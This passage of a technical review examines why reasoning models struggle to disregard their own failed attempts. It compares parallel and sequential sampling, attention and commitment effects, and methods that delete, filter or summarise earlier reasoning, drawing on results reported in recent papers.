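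Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, investigated why separate attempts and repeated revisions perform differently. They tested both on AIME 2025 and on programming problems, using Qwen3, DeepSeek's distilled models and Gemini 2.5. Separate attempts did better when both methods produced the same number of solutions. For revisions, showing the model only its latest solution worked slightly better than showing it all the earlier ones, and "Please re-answer" worked better in mathematics than asking it to look for faults.

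The gap remained when the researchers also chose among the revisions by vote, and even when they used a perfect checker, so the vote was not the main reason for it. The length of the context was not the main reason either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63% when the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem.

The models did explore less when earlier solutions were in the context. Their revised solutions resembled one another more than separate solutions did, and they thought much less, in some cases for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions made the same faulty argument in almost the same words and gave the same wrong answer. Because the revisions used less thinking, some of the gap may come from less computation rather than from the earlier solutions themselves.

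Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured the cost in dollars. They compared five inexpensive reasoning models with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. Only two of the five could run the revision method. The stronger of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had the following results on 60 competition maths problems.

| Method | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
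|---|---|---|
| Flash, one attempt | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, one attempt with a critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, vote among three attempts | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three attempts and its own choice among them | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 | $0.103 |

The three attempts solved more problems than the revision but also cost more, so the table does not show which is the better use of the same money. At these prices, the stronger model was better value than either. With only 60 problems, even the rise from 46 to 52 could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons in the study. Revision gained two problems, but it corrected a wrong answer in only one of them. In the other, the model had given no answer the first time.

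Programming gave a clearer result because the problems came with example tests. Each of the five models wrote two programs for each problem, and the method kept the one that passed more examples. Across 500 combinations of model and problem, this gave 31 more right answers than a single attempt and turned no right answers wrong. Revision did worst where mistakes had lasting consequences. In simulated tasks with everyday apps, Flash completed 78 of 160 when it worked normally and 55 when it reviewed its progress every two steps.

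Whether long reasoning works better than repeated attempts can also depend on the programming test. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with long reasoning to eight attempts without it, using example tests to choose among the eight. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the eight attempts came within 0.2 points of the long attempt's accuracy and took less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, a similar set, the long attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and faster.

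### Problems that need one long attempt

Separate attempts also have a weakness when a problem's steps must be done in order, because many short attempts may all end at the same early stage. For example, a proof may need one result before it can state the next, and a program may need a working data structure before anything else can run.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps in a fixed order and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single attempt without checking succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten such attempts take 100 steps, and at least one succeeds 68% of the time. Now suppose the model can check each step before moving on and redo it once if it is wrong. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time, and the whole solution succeeds 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). This takes about 12 steps plus the checking.

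This advantage depends on the model recognising the wrong step and making a second attempt at it that is as good as a fresh one. The experiments with failed branches and wrong drafts show that models often fail at both. When a program can run the code, the test output helps the model recognise the mistake, as it may have done when GPT-5.4-mini retried its failed bug repairs.

Parallel scaling also takes a lot of compute on problems that a model rarely solves. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once the easier problems are solved, each further success often takes exponentially more attempts, so progress eventually has to come from more work on individual answers.

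Several recent systems combine parallel attempts with successive rounds of reasoning. In *PaCoRe* (2026), a model makes many attempts at once, reduces each to a short message, and uses these messages to guide the next round. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 94.5% on HMMT 2025 this way, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5, but it processed about two million tokens. It had also been specially trained to combine messages. On programming problems, a model of the same size without that training gained nothing from the additional computation.

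## Why is it hard for a model to disregard text it has already written?

Researchers have proposed four explanations. Attention keeps all earlier text available, training on text rewards models for continuing in the same manner, models settle on an answer early, and rewards for the final answer do not directly penalize failed attempts. Each explanation starts from a well-established fact, but no experiment has shown how much any of them contributes to the loss of accuracy after a failed attempt. On the current evidence, the architecture allows a failed attempt to influence later text, and training largely determines how strong that influence is.

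### How much attention does a failed branch get?

To produce the next token, a language model runs many attention heads in each of its layers. A head gives every visible token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *j* = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

In softmax attention, a head combines information from all visible tokens in proportion to their weights. Softmax computes these weights with exponentials, which are never zero, so every visible token gets some weight.

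Suppose the context has 5,000 tokens and 4,000 of them belong to a failed branch. If an attention head scores all tokens equally, the branch gets 80% of the attention. To cut that share to 1%, the head has to score the branch's tokens about 6 units lower than the others. The branch's total weight is then 4,000 × e⁻⁶, or about 10, compared with 1,000 for the remaining tokens. Each token in the branch gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token outside it.

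Heads can learn to distribute attention very unevenly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six open-weight models on short prompts. On average, the last token of a prompt gave 64% to 80% of its attention to two tokens, itself and the first one. The first token is a start marker without meaningful content, and heads seem to attend to it by default when they have no specific function to perform.

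Attention weight therefore differs from influence. A head can give most of its weight to a token that contributes almost nothing, and a token with little weight can still matter if it carries strong information or if many heads attend to it. We can't tell how much the failed branch changes the next token, even from the 80% in the example.

Cheng and colleagues conjecture that contextual drag reflects a basic limit of attention-based models, which have no mechanism for truly resetting their reasoning. Standard attention cannot erase text, but it can give text a weight arbitrarily close to zero, so the inability to erase does not explain a loss of 10 or 30 percentage points. The study measured accuracy and similarity to the draft but did not measure attention.

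### Influence through later text

A failed branch can also affect the model through the text that follows it. For each token, every layer computes two vectors, which the software stores for reuse when later tokens attend to that token. Above the first layer, these vectors depend on what the token itself attended to. The stored vectors for a sentence after a failed branch may therefore contain information from the branch, and hiding the branch later doesn't remove that information from them.

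Recomputing the vectors without the branch solves that problem, but any later text that was based on the branch remains. In the invented example about multiples of 4 or 6, suppose the model rejects 41 and writes "so the true count must be slightly lower". If a program deletes the faulty sum, this sentence still points to a number just below 41, when the answer is 33.

These two routes follow from how the models work, but the size of their effects is unknown. The branch-deletion experiment by Feng and colleagues doesn't measure these effects, because the model had not yet written anything that built on the failed branch. Deleting a branch after the model has continued for several pages could well recover less than the 8 to 14 points they found.

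In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) looked for such effects by blocking attention to parts of a conversation after the user withdrew a piece of evidence. On their simplest task, blocking the model's earlier answer changed accuracy by only about one point, while blocking the original evidence lowered it by 12 points when the earlier answer was still right. The other three tasks showed no consistent pattern. The researchers blocked attention only from the last token of the prompt, so later tokens could still attend to everything. They assume that the stored vectors carry withdrawn evidence forward, but these results do not establish it.

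### Learning to continue a text

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in large amounts of text. In that text, a solution full of mistakes is more likely than a careful one to continue with another mistake, so a good predictor should take the quality of the earlier text into account. Sinha and colleagues propose that this causes self-conditioning. They point out that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation, which would explain why increasing model size did not remove the effect. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since they did not vary the training.

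Models also learn to rely on answers already in the text. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models given a finished chain of thought with an explicit wrong answer followed that answer in 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the test, regardless of the reasoning before it. But when two small Qwen2.5 models wrote their own solutions to school maths problems, they built up the answer gradually, with fewer than 4% of the correct answers available after the first step. The same model can work through a problem step by step and still copy an answer that is already in the context.

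The ability to build on earlier text is what lets a model learn from examples in a prompt or use a correct draft. Ignoring the context therefore has a price. The results for GPT-OSS-20B in Cheng and colleagues' study show how high it can be. Averaged over the four sets of competition mathematics, the model scored 51% from a clean start, 73% with a correct draft and 18% with a wrong one. If *c* is the share of drafts that are correct, then

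accuracy with drafts = 0.73*c* + 0.18(1 − *c*)

This exceeds 51% only when *c* is above about 60%. With fewer correct drafts, GPT-OSS-20B would do better to ignore them all. (The calculation treats all problems alike. In practice, correct drafts are more common on easier problems, where the model needs them less.)

Ideally, a model would use correct drafts and ignore wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to do this by solving the problem afresh whenever it judged a draft wrong. Its average score with wrong drafts rose from 18% to 27%, but its score with correct drafts fell from 73% to 48%. It no longer benefited from correct drafts, even though half the training examples taught it to reuse them. The model may have rejected too many correct drafts, or the training may have made it worse at mathematics in general.

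### When does a model settle on an answer?

A model might stick to a wrong idea because it had already settled on an answer before it appeared to reconsider. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an early form of this, the guess a model would make before any reasoning. They had R1, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-14B answer each question 64 times without thinking, then compared these guesses with the answer after normal reasoning. On one AIME problem, R1's guesses lay between 15 and 25. It reached the correct answer, 211, through reasoning, but then used many more tokens rechecking it.

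The same pattern held in letter counting, logic problems and AIME 2024, where the half of the chains with answers furthest from the initial guesses was 21% to 43% longer than the other half. The models took about equally long to reach their first answer in both groups, and most of the extra text came afterwards. This suggests that the difference wasn't only due to harder problems producing both bad guesses and long chains.

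To test for a causal effect, Dang and colleagues changed the guess. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on statements such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'" and then asked it to count the letters. As a control, they trained it on statements about other words.

| Statements in training | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, about the tested word | 454.9 | 83.4 |
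| Wrong, about other words | 355.5 | 89.5 |
| Correct, about the tested word | 412.1 | 76.6 |
| Correct, about other words | 600.8 | 67.0 |

(The top two rows use words the model had guessed well, and the bottom two use words it had guessed poorly.) The results show that, for this model and task, wrong guesses caused the model to reason longer and correct ones caused it to reason less.

The researchers also deleted the question from the context as soon as the model reached its first answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter. This test is less specific, because deleting the question also leaves the model with less to check its answer against. In letter counting, chains with poor initial guesses were still 15% longer than the others after the deletion, down from 31%. The model's reasoning usually restates the question, which may be enough to bring the guess back.

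A model's first impression comes from the question and from what the model learned in training. The model never writes it down, so deleting failed attempts would not remove it. It also seems to fade fairly quickly. When Dang and colleagues interrupted the letter counting after each sentence and asked for an answer, the model had usually replaced its guess after one step of reasoning, in which it spelled out the word. This took longer on a subset of questions with strong guesses.

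In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of interruption to whole chains of thought from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They made the model answer after each sentence and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

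After the boundary, the models often wrote that they were rechecking or doubting the answer, but the answer hardly ever changed. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers located the boundary in hindsight, so a model that changes its answer late also has a late boundary. The researchers also excluded chains in which reasoning added little confidence. Even so, many expressions of doubt evidently have no effect on the answer, which fits the finding that reasoning models seldom abandon a wrong answer once they have written it.

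Before the boundary, by contrast, the models gave up ideas. In many of its chains, GPT-OSS-20B held one or more intermediate guesses with high confidence and later replaced them. Separate chains for the same MATH-500 problem mostly contained the same intermediate guesses, with a typical overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means the model tends to arrive at the same guess even when it hasn't seen it before, so when a model returns to an answer it has rejected, the earlier text may not be the reason.

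Probes of internal activity give similar results on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues found that in 215 of R1's 522 answers to general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. Backtracking and similar turns were about half as frequent per step in these answers as in the others. So the model changes course more often when it is uncertain, but it also does so when the answer seems settled. The researchers found that turns in the text did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's output.

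A probe's success at reading an answer from a model's internal activity also doesn't prove that the model has settled on that answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. A probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Scalena and colleagues' main result is less exposed to this problem because it comes from the answers the model gives when interrupted.

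Together, these studies show that models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, but not that failed branches cause them to settle on wrong answers.

### Rejected and retracted statements

When a model writes that 41 is wrong, its context contains both the number and the rejection. Zhou and colleagues tested how models handle negation, using sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the probabilities of two next words, one that fits the sentence and one that would fit it without the "not". Across six models, the right word was more probable in 92% to 97% of the affirmative sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Guessing would give 50%.

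The models usually registered the negation, since adding "not" shifted the odds towards the right word in at least 95% of cases. The shift was often too small because attention in the later layers promoted words associated with the negated concept. Restricting this late attention to the first and current tokens raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%, though these scores are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best choice of layer. The attention heads responsible emerged during the initial training on text.

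Zhou and colleagues traced the mechanism that processes negation correctly in two of the models. Attention first moves the "not" to the position of the concept it negates. Later layers then build a representation of the alternative, for example "solid" or "liquid" for "not gas", and to a lesser extent suppress the concept itself. A model could similarly represent that an attempt has failed while another part of it still promotes the attempt's answer. This is a conjecture for long chains of thought, since the experiment used single sentences and no extended reasoning.

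Not every model has this difficulty. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether base models, which have had only the initial training on text, could judge negated statements about geography. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes could perfectly separate true statements from false ones, but OLMo 2 made little use of this information in its answers, and Apertus tended to rate the false statements as truer. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the same kind of statement perfectly. All four are transformers, the standard attention-based design, which suggests that the difference comes from training.

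Withdrawing a statement is different from denying it. In Park and colleagues' simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. If the user then withdraws the statement about priority, B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

The ten open-weight models tested always chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change but only 46.7% of cases where it should stay the same. Some explained their choice by comparing only the remaining candidates, as if the user had ruled B out. Writing a brief reason raised accuracy to 74.5% in cases where the answer should stay the same. Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence added about three points on average across four tasks.

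Here the models abandoned an answer they should have kept, which is the opposite of contextual drag. On one of the other three tasks, which involved tracking changing facts, the models showed the reverse pattern when they answered directly. Disregarding a statement properly means working out what would follow without it. A model can fail at this by holding on to the conclusion or by dropping it too readily, and reducing the influence of earlier text would help only when the model holds on.

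### Rewards for the final answer

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers does not directly penalize a failed branch of reasoning. If the branch makes a correct answer less likely, training penalizes it indirectly, but only slightly.

Suppose half of a model's chains for a problem contain a certain failed branch, and those chains succeed 20% of the time while the rest succeed 30% of the time. This difference is close to the one Feng and colleagues measured for R1's first failed branch. With the formula used to train R1-Zero, right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. On average, chains with the branch get −0.12 and the others +0.12, so training discourages the branch only weakly. The advantage also applies to every token in a chain, so when a chain recovers and ends correctly, training makes both the failed branch and the recovery more likely.

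This arithmetic shows that the pressure is weak, but it is still a conjecture that this weakness explains the harm done by failed branches. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B by rewarding only correct final answers, and its accuracy after a wrong draft rose by just 2 to 5 points on the four maths sets. That fits the explanation, but a single training run is weak evidence.

The same kind of reward may also help models disregard mistakes. Sinha and colleagues give it as one of two reasons why Qwen3 shows no self-conditioning in thinking mode.

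### Is the architecture the limit?

Models with this architecture differ in how well they disregard failed attempts, which suggests that attention itself does not make it impossible. In mathematics, Nemotron-32B recovered after rejecting a wrong draft, but GPT-OSS-20B largely did not. Even the same Qwen3 networks differed in self-conditioning depending on whether their thinking mode was on, though the removal of earlier thoughts may account for part of that difference.

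Training can change the behaviour too. Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on retractions, which improved their accuracy substantially on the same kind of task but only modestly on other tasks. Sinha and colleagues state that their results describe current models and are not inherent properties of transformers.

A weaker version of the architectural claim still holds. Standard attention keeps failed text available by default, so a model has to learn to ignore it and may not do so completely. A different architecture might make this easier. Sinha and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, which combines standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, could carry out more steps in a single turn than larger models that use standard attention alone. But they measured how long the models could sustain a calculation, not how well they ignored mistakes, and the models also differed in their training. A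 proper test would train two architectures on the same data and give both the same failed attempts.

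## Does it help to delete or summarise failed attempts?

Deleting failed attempts can help, but most methods tested in 2025 and 2026 changed average accuracy by only a few percentage points, and some lowered it. Feng and colleagues raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points by cutting out failed branches, but they tested only chains they knew had ended in wrong answers. In ordinary use, a program has to select which chains to cut and where, and a bad cut removes correct work.

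### Cleaning up a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning a wrong draft before the model used it. In both, the model has to judge the draft without being told that it is wrong.

To rewrite a draft, the model first reads it with the problem and writes an improved version. It then starts again with only the problem and the improved version in its context, and writes its solution.

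Filtering has three stages. First, the model writes a plan from the problem alone, without calculations or an answer. Next, it reads the plan and the draft, and copies out only the steps that are correct and fit the plan. Finally, it solves the problem with those steps in its context.

On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% from a clean start, 16.9% with the wrong draft, 33.3% after rewriting and 43.7% after filtering. These figures overstate the benefit of rewriting and filtering, because the last step of both methods also drops the instruction to check the draft, which had greatly lowered this model's score. With the wrong draft but without that instruction, the model scored 26.7%, so rewriting added about 7 points and filtering 17. The table uses the score without the instruction as the baseline for the wrong draft. The maths columns are averages over the four sets of competition problems.

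| Model | Maths: clean start (% right) | Wrong draft | Rewritten | Filtered | GPQA-Diamond: clean start | Wrong draft | Rewritten | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 53.0 | 68.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 81.6 | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9 | 47.4 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 51.6 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 55.7 |
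| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 49.3 | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 27.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 47.8 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 45.3 |

On GPQA-Diamond, filtering brought every model to within about four points of its clean-start score, while rewriting recovered less than half of the loss. One possible reason is that a model that finds no error in the draft's answer copies it into the new version. Filtering extracts individual steps, so the answer is more likely to be left out.

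But a program can get the clean-start score without extra computation by deleting the draft. Cheng and colleagues estimate that either cleaning method at least doubles the computation, so cleaning is worthwhile only if it beats a clean start, which requires the model to get something useful from the failed draft. Compared with a clean start on HMMT 2025, rewriting raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 58.6% to 62.2% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 61.0% to 68.8%, and filtering raised Nemotron-32B's from 80.4% to 92.0%. Some of this gain may come from the additional work, since a model that rewrites a draft and then solves the problem has worked on it twice, while a model with a clean start gets only one try.

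Filtering also keeps any error that the model fails to recognise. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B scored 70.6% from a clean start but 39.1% with a filtered draft. On the code test, GPT-OSS-20B scored about 12 points lower with a filtered draft than from a clean start.

### Going back to before the mistake

A program can cut a chain of thought back to an earlier point while the model is still reasoning. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to cut just before a "thinking trap", their term for an early wrong assumption that the model's later checks fail to overturn. In one of their geometry problems, a model wrongly assumed that all the corners of a polygon lie on one circle and built the rest of the chain on that assumption. When the program cut the chain before the assumption, the model worked out the real shape and got the right answer.

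To find such traps, the researchers collected 6,000 chains from four models on 1,500 competition maths problems that not all of the models could solve. A program split each chain into numbered paragraphs. Another model, GLM-4.7, then read these alongside the correct answer and identified the earliest wrong assumption that restricted the rest of the reasoning. Two people checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 93%.

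By this method, 89% of 484 wrong answers contained a trap. The share ranged from 93% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B. The overall figure is less striking than it sounds, because nearly every wrong solution has a first serious mistake and GLM-4.7 was instructed to identify exactly one.

The labels also sometimes contradict the outcomes. In 406 of the 4,680 usable records, the model was labelled as never escaping a trap, yet its answer was right.

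Chen and colleagues then trained a small Qwen3 model on 3,661 of the labelled chains. It reads a chain without knowing the correct answer and predicts where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to escape without help. The program acts on the second prediction:

- At 60% or more, it leaves the chain alone.
- Between 10% and 60%, it cuts the chain before the trap and lets the model continue.
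- At 10% or less, it makes the same cut but also raises the randomness of the sampling or adds a sentence telling the model to rethink the problem completely.

The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, with four attempts per problem.

| Model | Without restarts (% right) | With restarts | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9 | 50.6 | 33% |
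| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3-8B | 64.5 | 69.1 | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0 | 68.5 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6 | 79.2 | 20% |

Only the 8-billion-parameter model improved by much. Changes of one or two points could be chance, since the competitions are small.

Where the chain is cut seems to matter. When GPT-OSS-20B continued from just before the trap, it reached the right answer 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% from later points where it was already questioning its work and 4.3% from random points. Part of this advantage seems to come from cutting early, since an earlier cut tends to help in any chain heading for a wrong answer, and 44% of the traps lie in the first fifth of the chain.

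A comparison with cuts at fixed points is more informative. On four of the five tests, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.5% without restarts, 72.6% to 73.1% with cuts a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and 73.9% with cuts at the predicted trap. Roughly half or more of this model's small gain therefore did not depend on finding the trap. For the 4-billion-parameter model, fixed cuts brought no real gain, and cuts at the predicted trap added 2.4 points.

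### Deleting passages while the model reasons

Cutting a chain back also throws away everything after the mistake. In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead delete individual passages and keep the text around them. After every 5,000 tokens of reasoning, a program switches on a small set of extra weights that they added to the reasoning model. The model then reads its chain and lists the passages it no longer needs, giving only the opening and closing words of each. The program deletes these passages and switches the weights off, and the model resumes reasoning.

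The training examples came from 1,000 chains of thought on maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through them in blocks of 1,000 tokens and proposed about 8,000 deletions. To test each deletion, the reasoning model continued eight times from the original text and eight times from the shortened text. The researchers kept the 6,648 deletions that did not lower the number of right answers. With only eight continuations of each text, a deletion that lowered the chance of success from 60% to 50% would still pass about 44% of the time.

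They tested the method on six sets of hard questions, mostly mathematics. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No deletion (% right) | Deletion by the untrained model | Deletion by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Free() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57.5 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.2 | 67.5 | 70.1 | 70.5 |

The two smaller models clearly benefited from training to delete. For the largest, Free() was only 0.4 points better than asking Gemini. The extra weights trained for Qwen3-8B also worked on text by another company's model, DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale, whose score on a set of olympiad problems rose from 83.5% to 85.9%. That rise could be chance, since each problem was answered only once.

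It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from removing failed attempts, because the instructions for proposing deletions covered digressions and repetition as well as corrected errors and abandoned lines of reasoning. Of Qwen3-8B's 480 chains on AIME problems, 31 reached the context limit, and 26 of those were stuck in a loop. Deleting text can break a loop and make room for more reasoning even if the failed attempts were harmless.

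The most dramatic result has the weakest evidence behind it. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam where the ordinary Qwen3-235B had written more than 80,000 tokens, its accuracy was zero. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy with Free() as about 50% in one place and 28% in another, and they caution that there were few such questions. They also picked the questions by the length of the ordinary model's attempt. A very long attempt has often gone badly, so a second attempt by the ordinary model might have done better too.

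Free() reduced the memory Qwen3-235B needed to store its context by 45%, but raised the average time per question from 353 to 552 seconds. Part of the delay comes from recomputing the stored vectors of the text after each deletion. Reusing the old vectors might cut the delay to about 20%, but they may still carry information from the deleted text. In small pilot experiments, recomputing and reusing the vectors gave nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the leftover information matters little, at least for the kinds of passage that Free() deletes.

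Two existing, cruder methods, which delete tokens that have received little attention, lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by 2.2 and 6.6 points. The model often fell into loops, apparently because the gaps broke up its reasoning.

### Keeping only the outcome of each step

In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) remove all exploratory work, whether or not it failed. Their model alternates between a block of exploration and a short block that states the outcome. After each outcome, a program deletes the exploration that led to it.

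The researchers split a million maths solutions, including their reasoning, wherever a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hmm" appeared. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then summarised each piece, called an exploration block, in a sentence or two, called its outcome. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron-8B on the result, then trained it again with each exploration block hidden from all text after its outcome. Exploration blocks averaged 689 tokens and outcomes 103, so deleting a block and keeping only its outcome saves about 85% of the tokens.

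Across seven maths tests, the model averaged 71.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.6% after training on the alternating blocks. When the program deleted the exploration, the average fell to 67.2%. On AIME 2024, the score fell from 63.3% to 46.7%, or from 19 problems solved to 14. Writing down outcomes seems to have raised scores, but removing the work behind them lowered scores by more.

Sarwar and colleagues blame the summaries, which can miss the point of a block, and the splitting, which can cut a step in half. Splitting at "Wait" can also separate a failed attempt from the reason for rejecting it. In the invented example about multiples of 4 or 6, the first block would end with 25 + 16 = 41, and its outcome would record 41 as a finding. The reason for rejecting 41 would be in the next block, and if that block's summary left it out, the model would have the wrong result and no sign that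 it was in doubt.

This experiment shows that deleting all the working is harmful for one 8-billion-parameter model with summaries written by another model, though part of the loss may come from the second round of training. It doesn't show that deleting only the failed attempts is harmful.

### Carrying a short state forward

Some methods go further and restart the context at intervals, keeping only the problem and a short piece of text carried over from the previous context.

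In InftyThink, a 2025 method, the model itself writes the text carried from one round to the next. It reasons for a while, summarises its progress, and starts the next round with only the problem and the latest summary. The original version learned this by imitating examples. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning that gives all the rounds a shared reward if the final answer is right, so the model is rewarded for writing summaries that later lead to a correct answer.

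DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 47.3% on three maths tests and GPQA-Diamond after reinforcement learning with ordinary long chains, and 54.0% after the same training with summaries. On AIME 2024, it scored 38.8% without summaries and 50.9% with them. The model with summaries also generated about 40% more tokens, which may explain some of the gain, but it took a third less time because each round had a short context. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the advantage was only 1.6 points.

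The quality of the summaries depends on training. Before reinforcement learning, replacing the small model's summaries with those of a separate Qwen3 model raised the small model's AIME 2024 score from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same swap lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4%. The small model had evidently learned to write the kind of summary it could use. Yan and colleagues warn that a poor early summary can ruin all the later reasoning, since the model can no longer look up the steps that the summary replaced.

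*The Markovian Thinker*, by Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), describes a method that uses no summaries. The model reasons for 8,000 tokens, and the program then deletes everything except the problem, roughly the first 100 tokens of the reasoning, and the last 4,000. The model writes another 4,000 tokens and the program repeats the cut. The program therefore deletes nearly every token between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens after the model wrote it.

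The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, trained this way to think for up to 24,000 tokens, did as well as or slightly better than the same model trained on unbroken chains of that length. The main benefit is that training needs less computation. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with chains averaging about 95,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 chip instead of 27.

They also tried the method on larger models without further training, with a window of 16,000 tokens. By majority vote, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 159 when it kept its whole chain. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 138 either way. GPT-OSS-120B solved one fewer problem with the method on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

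Forgetting old failed attempts hardly changed the scores, which should have risen if those attempts did the models much harm. The harm from old failures and the benefit of old correct steps may cancel out, or the failures may already have influenced the text that the program carries forward. The model can also still see a failed branch for thousands of tokens after leaving it, when the branch would probably do the most damage. These results are therefore weak evidence about recent failures, but they suggest that a long record of earlier work helps the model surprisingly little on mathematics and science questions.

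Crosswords are different, because the solver needs the words it has already found. Both models did about as well with deletion as without it on 7-by-7 grids, but they did worse with deletion on 14-by-14 grids, where the entries may not fit into the text carried forward.

### What deletion can lose

Even a strong model can misjudge which text is still needed. In one geometry problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the passage in which Qwen3 had set up coordinates, and Qwen3 immediately wrote the same set-up again. That mistake only wasted time, but restarting GPT-OSS-20B at every suspected trap, regardless of its chance of escaping, lowered its average score from 71.5% to 69.1%.

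As with revising an answer, the effect of restarts depends on the balance between chains that they rescue and chains that they spoil:

change in accuracy = w × c × s − (1 − w) × f × h

Here *w* is the share of chains heading for a wrong answer, *c* is the share of those that the program cuts, and *s* is the chance of success after such a cut. Among good chains, *f* is the share that the program cuts, and *h* is the chance that a good chain fails after being cut.

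GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in about 19% of its attempts. If the program cut all of these and 17.5% of the restarts succeeded, as for GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy would rise by 3.4 points. The 17.5% comes from harder problems, so the real rate may be higher. But if the program also cut a fifth of the good chains and a fifth of those restarts failed, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, erasing nearly all of the gain. This trade-off may explain why restarts did not help the strongest of the four models.

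Deleting a failed attempt also creates a real risk that the model will repeat it, because separate chains for the same problem tend to contain the same guesses. In the branch-deletion experiment, leaving a short note about the failure never did better than plain deletion. Keeping the output of a failed test is a more promising way to prevent repetition.

These methods are also hard to use widely because the programs that companies commonly use to run language models are not built to delete text from the middle of a chain. Sarwar and colleagues had to write their own program, which was much slower, and Zheng and colleagues accepted the extra computation of recomputing. Restarting with a short state is easier because each stretch is a new request with a new prompt. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for removing reasoning apply only to completed turns, so they do not show whether cutting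 a failed branch out of a chain in progress would make those companies' models more accurate.

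## Can models be trained to start afresh after a mistake?

Training can make a model recover more often from a failed attempt, but published methods have so far restored only part of the lost accuracy or worked mainly on small models and narrow tasks. Some also made the model worse at using correct earlier work. Depending on the method, training rewards the model for correcting a mistake, continuing as if it were not there, or avoiding it in the first place.

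### Correcting a finished answer

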